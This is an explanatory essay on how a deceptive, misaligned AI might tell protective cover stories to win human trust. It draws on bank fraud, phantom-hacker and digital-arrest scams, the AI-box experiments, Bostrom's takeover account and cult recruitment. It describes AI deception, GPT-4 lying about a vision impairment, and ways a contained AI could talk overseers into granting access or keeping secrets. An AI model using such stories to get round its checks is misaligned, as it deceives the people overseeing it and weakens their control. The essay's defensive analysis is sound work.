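# How deceptive AI systems might use protective cover stories to win human trust

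## What is a protective cover story, and why might an AI use one?

A protective cover story is a false account in which the speaker claims to be protecting the listener, or something the listener values, and uses that claim to ask for help. Bank fraud is the most familiar example. A caller says that criminals have got into your account and that you must immediately move your money to a "safe" one, which the caller secretly controls. A deceptive AI system could tell stories with the same structure, and people who take AI risk seriously may be useful targets.

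The full pitch has four parts: a claimed threat (criminals are in your account), a claimed protector (the bank), a requested act (the transfer), and a reason not to check. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) describes a bold version of the last part, in which some criminals tell victims that their own bank is in on the fraud, then coach them to lie if a bank worker asks about the payment. This leads victims to suspect the one party that could expose the story. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a variant in which the caller poses as the police and invites the victim to join an undercover operation against fraud at a bank branch, so the victim believes they are the protector.

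An honest warning can share the first three parts. Real banks do phone customers about real fraud, and they may want the customer to act. But they will also give people time to make sure, according to Liz Ziegler, Lloyds' fraud prevention director. Ringing the bank on the number printed on your card is an independent check, which means testing the claim through a person, channel or measurement that the speaker does not control. The four parts are not a reliable test for lying, because a liar may skip the excuse and hope that nobody checks, and an honest person in a real emergency may well say "hurry".

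An AI in the caller's place would follow the same steps. It would report a danger, present itself as the defence, ask for something it does not have, and explain why the people who would normally be told should not be.

### Error, deception and manipulation

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, defines it almost the same way, as having goals that conflict with "the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by the security association ASIS International). An AI can be misaligned without lying, and an aligned AI can still say false things.

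Deception is harder to pin down, because researchers disagree about how much purpose it needs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically creates or keeps up false beliefs in the people who receive it. By that definition a chatbot that invents a citation has deceived its user, even if nothing in the system was aiming at anything. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, leave such inventions out. They set three conditions:

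- the listener's action brings the system some actual or possible benefit;
- the action is a reasonable one, given what the listener now believes;
- that belief differs from the system's own.

The narrower definition fits cover stories better, since a cover story always includes a request. It also excludes honest mistakes. If a monitoring program misreads a log and reports a break-in that never happened, someone may act on the false alarm, but the program has deceived nobody because the report matches its own analysis. The condition about reasonable action matters because people who fall for a protective story may be reasoning quite well from a false premise, so advice to "think harder" will not help them much. For example, moving your savings out of an account could be sensible if the account really were under attack.

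An account can deceive people even if every sentence in it is true. Shi and colleagues divide deception into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, their term for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. An AI could describe a real danger accurately and mislead people only about what the act it requests would do. Researchers know little about how often AI models mislead in this way. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that all 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion.

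Manipulation is influence that works through false or misleading claims, pressure or emotional exploitation instead of sound reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves the other person room to think it over. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and they consider manipulation a harm in itself, even when it fails. By that standard, a speaker who uses haste and secrecy to stop you thinking is manipulating you, even if the danger they warn of is real.

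In security, social engineering means getting access or approval by deceiving people instead of breaking technical defences. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". Claiming to protect someone is a quick way to gain their trust.

### Posing as a human, or speaking as itself

In a case OpenAI published in 2023, its model GPT-4 falsely told a person that it had a vision impairment in order to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Shi and colleagues cite this as an example of strategic deception, in which a system selects a misleading output because it serves an objective.

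A disguise like that fails if somebody checks who is behind it. You can call back on a known number, ask a colleague who has met the person, or insist on meeting them. Checking also exposes a sock puppet, a false identity that makes one party look like several independent ones, but you have to check each identity separately.

An AI that speaks openly as itself will pass every one of these tests. A call to its developer would confirm that the message came from the company's model, but not that the message was true. So people need to check the claim itself, using records and instruments that the AI cannot alter. It is much easier to check whether an intruder is in the servers than whether the AI means well. An AI that says it is on your side is making a statement about its objectives, and Shi and colleagues include promises and stated objectives among the things that a strategically deceptive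 system can misrepresent.

### Why a misaligned AI would need people

AI models run on other people's computers, with only the accounts and permissions their operators have granted. A model pursuing its own aims would run into those limits, but people can lift them. An engineer can widen its permissions or hand over a password. A manager can approve an action it may only propose. Money buys computing time and other people's work. Reputation is less obvious, but a respected person who vouches for a system, or argues publicly that its restrictions are unjust, may help it more than a stolen password would.

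An AI system would probably need human helpers most if it were capable but contained. A weak system cannot keep up a convincing story, and one that could escape by technical means would not need human help.

A system that could use a cover story would not necessarily try. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires both certain abilities and a propensity to use them against human intentions. Chen and colleagues write that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive once outside conditions trigger it, which seems too strong a claim for a survey of past cases to support. Their account of the triggers is more useful because it includes gaps in supervision, and a person who agrees to keep an AI's story secret creates such a gap. The impulse could also come from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers those who direct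 a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good.

Safety-minded people, meaning those who work on AI risk or take it seriously, are useful to such a system for several reasons. Some have access that a contained system lacks, because they test unreleased models, run the monitoring or have a say in what a company releases. Others have no access, but colleagues and officials trust their judgement. Safety-minded people also already believe that AI could do enormous harm. The bank caller must first convince you of a threat you had not thought about a minute earlier, but a system that warns of a reckless laboratory or a rogue model can skip that step with someone who has worried about these dangers for years.

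The same background ought to make them suspicious, since the idea that an AI might talk its way past its guards has circulated among them for more than twenty years. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that as people grow more attached to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, though how many would do so is very uncertain. A deceptive AI could appeal to these people with a cover story in which the AI itself needs protection.

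### The AI-box experiments and Bostrom's account

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought an AI could be kept safely in sealed hardware. It would have one text channel to its programmers, who would let it out only once they were convinced that it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI smarter than any human would convince them, and since no such AI existed, he offered to play the part.

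The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to Yudkowsky in a private chat for at least two hours and would collect $10 for keeping him in. Nathan Russell played in March 2002, and David McFadzean played in July for $20. Both let him out, although Yudkowsky told a mailing list afterwards that the second game took about four hours. He later said that he played three more games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

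Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. Secrecy was a rule of the game, and in July 2002 he explained that he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. Because of the rule, nobody else can learn how he did it, including whether he told a protective story.

Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right. There were only five games. The first two gatekeepers stood to lose just $10 and $20 by giving in, and doing so would not have released a dangerous machine. One later gatekeeper who released him has written about being curious about his method and intending not to care about the money. Other conditions made the AI player's task harder than a real AI's might be. The player was only human, and the guards of a real AI could not stop guarding it after two hours.

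The rules that Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game are more informative than the scores. The gatekeeper may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper tests a cure the AI has offered, or inspects its source code, the person playing the AI decides the result. He chose these rules because he wanted to know whether words alone could move a determined person, and because he assumed an AI that could rewrite its own code and fake the appearance of its thoughts. But under these rules the gatekeeper has, in effect, agreed before the game starts not to check anything independently. The games are therefore weak evidence that a person alone with a persuasive speaker can give way, and they don't show what would happen if that person could call someone for advice. Yudkowsky suggested variants, including one in which the AI must persuade a majority or all of a committee of gatekeepers, but he left others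 to run them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including hacking, strategy, making money and social manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action the AI wants. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares covertly.

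Bostrom called these abilities superpowers, by which he meant that the AI would have to be substantially better at them than the rest of civilisation combined. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading group quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that an AI might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This dispute matters less for cover stories than one might expect, because bank fraudsters without superpowers still deceive some of the people they ring.

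### Where the comparison with fraudsters breaks down

Unlike a phone scammer, an AI that says something false may not know it is false or have anything to gain from saying it. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The user would read the same sentence in any of three cases. The model may lack the facts and make up something plausible. It may have mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an aim, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

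An AI might tell a protective cover story deliberately or without a plan. Novels and films are full of urgent warnings and lone defenders, and a model might produce both just by continuing a tense conversation in the style it seems to call for. That may partly explain Spiral personas, Adele Lopez's name for a recurring chatbot character that urges users to spread it or act for it. The harm to someone who hands over a password is much the same whether or not the model had a plan.

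Researchers have some ways to distinguish a habit of agreeing with people from lies chosen to serve a goal. They can change what a model stands to gain from deceiving and see whether its behaviour changes, read its written reasoning, compare its promises with what it does later, or probe its internal states. Shi and colleagues argue that even these methods yield only the best-supported explanation of an output, and that some outputs will involve both. Developers need that explanation to choose a remedy, because better training signals may cure the habit, whereas a system that chooses its lies to serve a goal needs constraints on that goal.

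The person being told the story can do almost none of this during the conversation. They might find no motive even though the story is false, or catch the AI in a falsehood that wasn't part of a plan. But they can still find out whether the threat exists and what the requested act would do.

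## How does fraud that poses as protection work?

A fraudster who poses as a protector has to keep the victim from finding out whether the danger is real and where the money will go. One example is the fake bank call, known as safe-account fraud. Banks and regulators have collected thousands of reports of these calls, which follow a similar pattern.

### From the first call to the transfer

According to UK Finance, criminals often research their victims before contacting them, using information from earlier scams and data breaches to make the approach sound genuine. A stranger who knows which bank you use and what you bought last week seems to have access to your records.

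First contact can come by phone, text, email or pop-up window. *False alarm, real scam* (2025), from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), analysed reports from people aged 60 and over who lost $10,000 or more in 2024 to someone impersonating a business or government agency. Of these people, 41% said the first contact was a phone call. Another 15% said it was an online advert or pop-up, typically a fake Microsoft or Apple security alert with a number to ring. Scams that begin on a screen usually move to the phone, where people are easier to frighten and find it harder to think.

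The caller then poses as someone in authority, often from a bank's fraud team, the police or a government department, and tells the victim about a made-up threat. The FTC hears three main versions: someone is using your account, your details have turned up in a crime such as drug smuggling, or a hacker is in your computer. In the crime version, the victim is supposedly a suspect as well as a target, so the caller can offer both to clear their name and to save their money.

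At this point many people would call their bank or ask a relative, so the caller forbids it, often claiming that the bank's own staff are involved. The caller also stays on the line, which the FTC thinks is partly to keep the victim away from any friend or relative "in a calmer state of mind" who might realize the story is false.

The victim then transfers the money, often in more than one payment. UK Finance counted 19,196 payments in the 6,016 cases in which someone posing as police or bank staff took money in 2025, or about three per case. Victims may lose everything they can reach, because someone who thinks thieves are inside their account has no reason to leave any money there. "They really move all of their funds," Patty Hsue, an FTC official, said in a report by Quartz (2026). By contrast, someone who pays for a holiday flat that doesn't exist loses only the price of the holiday.

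### Phantom hackers and digital arrests

In 2023 the FBI's *"Phantom Hacker" Scams Target Senior Citizens* warned of a longer version in which three impostors work in sequence. The first poses as a technician, gets the victim to install software that gives the caller remote access, pretends to run a virus scan and reports a break-in. The fake technician then asks the victim to open their financial accounts and look for unauthorised charges, which lets the gang see which account is worth most. The technician tells the victim to expect contact from the fraud department of the bank or broker that holds that account.

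A second impostor calls as expected, says that a foreign hacker has got in, and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe" account, perhaps at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The caller also tells the victim not to reveal the real reason for the transfer to anyone. The payments may continue for months. A third impostor, posing as a government employee, may pressure the victim until they give in.

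Each impostor vouches for the next. The fake bank employee confirms what the fake technician predicted, so the victim seems to have two independent sources for the break-in, when both roles are played by the same gang. If the victim starts to doubt the fake government employee, the gang may send further false evidence, such as a letter on what looks like official letterhead. An AI system could play all three roles by itself.

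Fraudsters in India use a harsher version known as digital arrest. The caller claims to be from the police, customs or the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal investigators, and says that a parcel, phone number or bank account in the victim's name has turned up in a criminal case. The fraudsters then keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days, while people in uniform ask questions. They tell the victim to transfer money so that it can be checked and shown to be clean, and promise to return it. Digital arrest does not exist in Indian law, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on his monthly radio programme in October 2024.

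One victim that year was S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of the textile company Vardhman. The callers linked him to a money-laundering case, watched him over video and staged an online hearing with a man posing as India's chief justice. He transferred 70 million rupees, then worth more than $800,000.

A phantom-hacker gang relies on the victim to keep the secret, while a digital-arrest gang can watch the victim's room. The scams also differ in how they offer protection. The phantom hacker's victim fears a thief and trusts the official, while the victim of a digital arrest fears the official but believes that only the official can make the danger go away.

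### What these frauds cost

UK losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell from a peak of £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Cases fell faster, from 29,406 to 6,016, so the average loss roughly doubled to about £9,200. Victims got 80% of the money back.

UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused the drop by teaching customers how banks behave. Its figures can't confirm this because they leave out failed attempts. Some gangs may instead have moved to other frauds, since losses to investment scams rose 40% in the same year.

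American losses, by contrast, are rising. Complaints to the FBI about people posing as government officials rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, and losses almost doubled, according to Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records far larger losses to fake technical support than to government impersonation. The FTC received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to impostors of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure.

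| Source | Category | Cases or complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | Police or bank staff impersonation | 6,016 | £55.5 million |
| FBI | Technical and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion |
| FBI | Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million |
| FTC | Business impersonation | not given | nearly $1 billion |
| FTC | Government impersonation | not given | about $920 million |

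Adding the American rows together could count the same fraud twice, because one victim can report to both agencies. The categories also cover more than safe-account fraud. For instance, the FTC has brought a government-impersonation case over a scheme to sell health insurance. None of these figures include people who never report a fraud.

Some narrower figures cover scams that more closely resemble the protective story. In 2025, the FBI received roughly 725 complaints about couriers who collect cash or precious metals from victims of fake technicians and officials, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. The FTC found that combined losses among Americans aged 60 and over who lost more than $100,000 to business or government impostors rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024.

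Another 10,516 complaints to the FBI concerned recovery scams, in which someone offers to get back what an earlier fraudster took. These complaints involved $1.4 billion in losses, which may include money lost in the original fraud. People who have been cheated once evidently still trust others who offer to help, and the earlier fraud gives the new scammer a real threat to talk about.

Little of this seems to depend on AI. Only 574 of the 47,794 technical-support complaints mentioned it. However, the FBI suspects that many victims of investment scams never realise how much AI was involved, and the same may be true of victims of technical-support scams.

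### How authority, urgency and secrecy prevent a check

Authority makes checking someone's story feel unnecessary or rude. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued in *Influence* (1984) that deferring to experts and officials is usually sensible, so people respond to signs of authority, such as titles and uniforms, much as they would to real authority. He drew on experiments and on time he spent undercover among salespeople and fundraisers. The experimental support for the effect of authority is good. In 1974, for example, Leonard Bickman found that people in the street were more likely to obey a stranger's odd request if he wore a guard's uniform.

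A fraudster on the phone has to rely on a job title instead of a uniform to seem official. They can also ask the victim to confirm a date of birth or a recent payment "for security". This feels like a secure procedure, even though only the victim has proved who they are.

*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) collects cases in which the false protector was physically present. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose hosts researched common British scams and tried them on unsuspecting people on hidden camera. In one episode, two fake policemen pretended to arrest a jeweller's customer for buying a necklace with counterfeit cash. They took away the cash and the necklace as evidence, and the jeweller was extremely grateful to them.

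In another scam, a fake policeman gave a barman a pen that would supposedly write in green only on genuine banknotes. It was an ordinary green marker, so when an accomplice came in with forged notes, the barman tested them carefully and accepted them. A delivery driver was also trying to do the right thing when he found a notice saying that a warehouse door was broken and rang the number on it. The thieves answered, then came out and took £10,000 worth of televisions.

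The barman's check with the pen made things worse, because it gave him a reason to trust notes that he might otherwise have looked at more closely. If an AI offered engineers its own tool for detecting rogue AIs, the tool could give them false confidence in the same way.

Urgency makes checking seem risky. If you believe thieves are emptying your account now, you may want to call the real bank but decide against it, because ten minutes on hold could cost you your savings. Stajano and Wilson argue that people under time pressure make decisions differently, and that hustlers steer them towards a way of deciding that involves less reasoning.

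The victim of a fake bank call is afraid of losing money they already have. Cialdini's point that the prospect of a loss moves people more than the prospect of a gain fits this case better than his related principle of scarcity, which writers on fraud often quote. The scarcity principle holds that people want things more when they are rare or about to run out. In one experiment he describes, people rated a biscuit as more desirable if it came from a jar of two than from a jar of ten.

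Secrecy keeps victims from telling the story to someone who isn't frightened and could check it. If the caller has told the victim to give the bank a false reason for the payment, even a cashier who asks a good question gets a false answer. Some gangs isolate victims physically. Wilson once watched a crew running a rigged card game in New York invite a woman forward while two accomplices kept her suspicious husband at the back of the crowd. By the time he got her attention, she had lost all her money.

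Stajano and Wilson's cases are good evidence of how a scam works but poor evidence of how often one succeeds, because the programme had no comparison group and its makers chose what to broadcast. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one applicant, who worked with London's police to help fraud victims, refused to give hers. The producer cut her from the episode despite protests. Stajano and Wilson published a peer-reviewed version in 2011, but peer review can't correct for refusals that the programme left out. Their claims and the FTC's about secrecy are plausible, but they rest on such cases and on victims' reports, and are much less well tested than the effect of authority.

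### An invented agency calls 644 people

Reports and surveys miss victims who are too ashamed to come forward or who never found out they were scammed. To avoid this problem, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a fake scam, described in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*. They invented a government body, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and used its name to contact 644 people in the Chicago area who were already in a long-running study of ageing. The participants were 85.6 years old on average, and more than three-quarters were women. A review board approved the deception, and the researchers did not ask for further consent.

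In October and November 2021 the researchers posted two letters to each person, emailed the 223 who had given an email address, and tried twice to reach everyone by phone. The cover story was that the agency had noticed unusual activity on the person's file, which mattered for their Social Security and Medicare benefits (the US public pension and health insurance for older people), and wanted to make sure the activity was authorised. A human agent handled the calls.

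Only 203 people answered or rang the agency. Of these, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. They asked what the agency was, questioned the agent's intentions or refused to cooperate. The other 106, or 16.4% of the whole sample, engaged without scepticism or gave the agent what it asked for. Nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information. Nearly 5% of the whole sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which US institutions often use to confirm identity.

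The 16.4% figure understates how well the call worked on those who heard it, because two-thirds of the sample never spoke to the agent. Just over half of those who did went along. But the researchers counted people as going along if they merely talked without raising doubts or confirmed that they had not changed their account, and the agent never asked for money.

The agent also used none of the high-pressure tactics common among fraudsters. So the experiment mainly tests the opening of the pitch, where the agent claims an agency's authority and delivers alarming news. It cannot show how many people would have gone on to empty an account. Yu and colleagues expect real fraudsters to do better, partly because they can use the name of an agency that exists.

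Low awareness of scams was the clearest predictor of going along. People who went along scored worse on awareness than the sceptics and those who never picked up, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They also scored about seven percentage points lower than the sceptics on financial literacy. When the researchers excluded the 82 people with dementia, only the link with scam awareness remained. Age, income, loneliness and general trust in others made no detectable difference.

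Of the 17 people who rang the agency themselves, 12 went along with it, compared with about half of those who took a call. The numbers are small, and people who ring the number in a letter presumably already believe the letter. Still, the difference may be one reason fraudsters like pop-ups with a phone number.

### Authority without a badge

A series of hoax calls in the United States shows how far people will go to obey someone who falsely claims authority. From the 1990s until 2004, someone posing as a police officer called fast-food restaurants and shops and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search employees. Reporters later counted about 70 such calls in about 30 states.

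On 9 April 2004 a man calling himself Officer Scott rang a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and gave a vague description of a young woman suspected of theft. The assistant manager thought it fitted an 18-year-old employee. The caller said he also had the restaurant's manager and McDonald's head office on the line, and that the employee could either be searched there or go to jail. The assistant manager took her to the back office and made her undress.

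When the restaurant got busy, the caller asked for someone else to watch the employee, and the assistant manager sent for her fiancé. He followed the caller's orders for about two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. The call lasted more than three hours.

The caller relied on a title, a confident manner and the claim that the assistant manager's own superiors approved. Nobody had checked a uniform, document or number. The assistant manager could have tested his claim at any time by phoning one of her superiors. The hoax ended after a maintenance worker was told to take over and refused. The assistant manager then phoned the restaurant's manager, who had been asleep at home and had not spoken to any police officer.

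The caller's claim about the manager's superiors probably mattered as much as his police title, because it suggested that the person she would naturally have consulted had already agreed. He also made the search look like a favour to the young woman, who he said would otherwise go to jail. The 70 calls show that the problem was not limited to one unusually obedient workplace, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many managers hung up on him. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the person giving orders was in the room, while Officer Scott gave his by phone. An AI that wrote to a junior engineer in the name of the security team would have about the same means of persuasion as he did.

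### Are only naive people fooled?

Yu and colleagues found no sign that better-educated people were more likely to see through the deception. The 106 people who went along with the invented agency had 16.4 years of education on average and the sceptics had 15.7, a difference small enough to be chance. But nearly everyone in the sample was well educated, so the experiment can't show how people with little schooling would have fared. Most of those who went along, 91 of the 106, did not have dementia.

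Professional experience isn't a reliable defence either. Oswal had run a large company for decades. In 2023, Charlotte Cowles was writing about personal finance for *New York* magazine's website The Cut when she handed a stranger a shoebox containing $50,000 in cash. In her 2024 account, the callers claimed to be from Amazon, then the FTC, then the CIA, and told her not to tell her husband. Cases like these get attention because the victims are surprising, so they show that expertise can fail but not how often.

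Researchers have not reached a consensus that older people are easier to defraud, according to *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024). In *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed five pandemic-related solicitations to 210 adults and found the oldest group no more willing to respond than the youngest. The FTC finds that older Americans are three times as likely as younger ones to report losing more than $100,000 to impostors, but older people are also more likely to have that much money.

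Knowing about this kind of fraud seems to help more than education does, though Yu and colleagues' data can't prove that the knowledge itself helps, because cautious people may both read about scams and hang up on strangers. UK Finance's explanation for the fall in British losses also suggests that knowledge helps, since customers who know that their bank will never ask them to move money to a safe account don't have to judge the caller.

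The FTC notes that scammers who send false security alerts exploit older people's vigilance about their money and identity. It cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which Americans worried about identity theft more often than any other crime. Scammers don't have to create that fear, and people who already have it may act on a warning more quickly.

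## How do cults recruit people who want to do good?

"Cult" is the everyday word for a small, demanding group whose leader claims special authority. Sociologists usually say "new religious movement", partly because "cult" is an insult and partly because these groups differ so much from one another. A group that wants people to give up their jobs and work for it unpaid needs their trust for years, while a bank fraudster needs a victim's trust for only a few hours. The group also needs some of its members to win the trust of others.

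Groups that recruit by deception tend to follow a similar sequence:

1. A friendly stranger makes contact without saying which group they belong to.
2. Members give the newcomer unusual warmth and attention.
3. They ask for something small, such as coming to dinner.
4. The requests grow, and members explain them as part of a mission to save other people.
5. Members name an enemy who wants the mission to fail.
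6. The newcomer sees less of outsiders who might raise doubts.

The order of these steps varies. An honest charity may also welcome people warmly, start them on small jobs and later ask for more. The warning signs are that the group hides its identity and treats outside opinion as a danger.

### Friendship before belief

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) traces how people joined a small religious group on the US West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper uses pseudonyms, but the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society identifies the group as the early Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The paper is based on observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963.

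Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for becoming a fully committed member. Three describe people before they meet the group: they have felt frustrated for a long time, they see their problems in religious terms, and they are looking for a new religious answer. The other four concern what happens around the time of that meeting: they have reached a turning point (such as leaving college or losing a job), grow attached to a member, have no outside ties strong enough to hold them back, and spend time with members every day.

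The group found recruits mainly by attending other people's religious gatherings and posing as seekers. One member, a former graduate student whom Lofland and Stark call Lester, went to a retreat to find recruits. A young housewife there felt at once that he was her brother, although they had never spoken. She sought him out, and he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was on earth.

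People usually came to like the members before they agreed with them. Lester entrusted his life to the group's missionary, Miss Lee, while he still saw flaws in her doctrine. Lofland and Stark sum up conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Personal ties could also lead people to leave before they stopped believing. A newly married student left in tears for the sake of his wife, who was embarrassed by the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

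Agreement alone rarely made someone an active member, so the group pressed sympathisers to move into its shared houses. One woman took 11 months to persuade. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

The evidence for the seven conditions is weaker than the evidence for the individual stories. Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts, and they built the model from the same people it was meant to explain. According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland, he later said he had not intended the model for wider use. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) compared it with conversions to Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement. They found little support for most of the conditions, but attachment to members and frequent contact with them still seemed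 essential.

Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, similarly argued that whether someone joins a movement in general depends largely on having a tie to a member and no competing ties. In most of the movements they compared, people had joined through someone they knew. Hare Krishna, whose members approached strangers in public places, was an exception. According to Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, researchers now widely think that protest movements also spread mainly through personal networks.

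*Patterns of Movement Recruitment* describes two research traditions. One holds that people join movements through dense social networks, and the other, from the sociology of religion, holds that they join because they lack such networks. Both can be right, because someone with few friends is easier to draw away from their existing life, while someone with many may bring friends along. This happened when Miss Lee's first American convert introduced her to two neighbours, one neighbour's husband and his workmate. Safety-minded people often know one another well, so a false story that convinced one respected researcher could reach others as advice from a friend.

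### Do small first requests lead to larger ones?

Christopher Edwards, who joined the Unification Church in California in the 1970s and later left, first went to a dinner. He then spent a week at the group's farm in Boonville and pledged to stay for three weeks. According to the New York Review of Books' account, he was working full-time for the church barely six weeks after the dinner.

Psychologists call this approach the foot-in-the-door technique. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in California in 1966. In their first experiment, a caller who claimed to represent a consumer group asked housewives eight questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

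The second experiment is closer to recruitment for a cause. Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Of those who had already accepted a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Nearly half agreed even when their earlier small favour had been for a different cause, keeping California beautiful. A different person from a different organisation made the second request, so the householders were not simply obliging someone they had got to know. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as the kind of person who helps good causes.

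Later experiments found much weaker effects. The original groups had no more than 36 people each. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined 15 years of research in 1983, they found a small average effect, and nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon also found a small effect in 1984, though it was larger for requests that served a social cause than for commercial ones. A small first step probably makes people somewhat more likely to take a large second one, especially if they want to help, but it can't explain by itself why somebody would give up a career.

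### How many people do cults actually recruit?

The best-known figures come from Eileen Barker, whom the Unification Church invited to study it. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recalls that a member asked her because he was worried that another sociologist was relying on the press and a disaffected former member. It took her about two years to start on her own terms, which included independent funding and a list of all British members from which to draw a random sample.

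For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker interviewed members of the Unification Church, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to a comparison group of non-members. British Religion in Numbers, a data archive, lists responses from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

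In her most important test, she followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. According to a 1984 review of the book in The Spectator, the church's hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. Even so, 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator, 4% were full-time members two years later. Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at around the same time and got very similar results.

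These figures mattered because many parents believed that the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. The idea of brainwashing drew on the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), about people whom the Chinese Communists had put through political re-education. In the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others extended it to religious groups that did not lock anyone up, arguing that affection, guilt and group pressure could take the place of physical confinement.

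Barker concluded that the church's techniques could be resisted and their effects reversed. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that Lifton studied only 40 people, described 11 in detail, and rejected the use of his ideas in legal attacks on cults. Richardson also points to high turnover in another group, The Family, formerly the Children of God. More than 57,000 young people joined it over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end.

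Some critics of cults replied that 4% was remarkably high for a short workshop. The evangelist Billy Graham persuaded only about 1% of his audiences to come forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. Other critics argued that brainwashing explains why people stay in a group, not why they join. The church's recruiters in northern California also hid more from newcomers than those in London did, so Barker's rates may not apply in California.

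Barker argues more convincingly than those who claim that recruiters can overpower almost anyone. Their claim rests on weak testimony. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that they relied largely on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemned the groups more harshly than people who had left on their own. But her figures don't show why some people did join.

A recruiter who can approach enough people does not need most of them to agree. At a 4% rate, a group that housed and entertained 1,000 guests would gain 40 long-term members, a modest return for the effort. An AI system that could hold thousands of conversations at once might do well with a far lower rate. The 4% figure should not be used to predict an AI system's success, though, because the London guests had already volunteered to spend days with the group.

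### Lying to people in order to save them

Cults can deceive recruits without brainwashing them. Someone who accepts a dinner invitation from a "community project" may be choosing freely, but on false information.

Members of the Unification Church used the term "heavenly deception" for lies that served the church. Former members have explained the doctrine as holding that Satan used deception to take the world from God, so God's people may use it to take the world back. Edwards learned the doctrine before he sold flowers in Berkeley. He told buyers that the money was for "deprived children", but it went into the church's bank accounts. Galanter reported from talks with members that about half of the church's American recruits in the early 1970s came in through deception, and that recruiters in the San Francisco area generally worked under cover.

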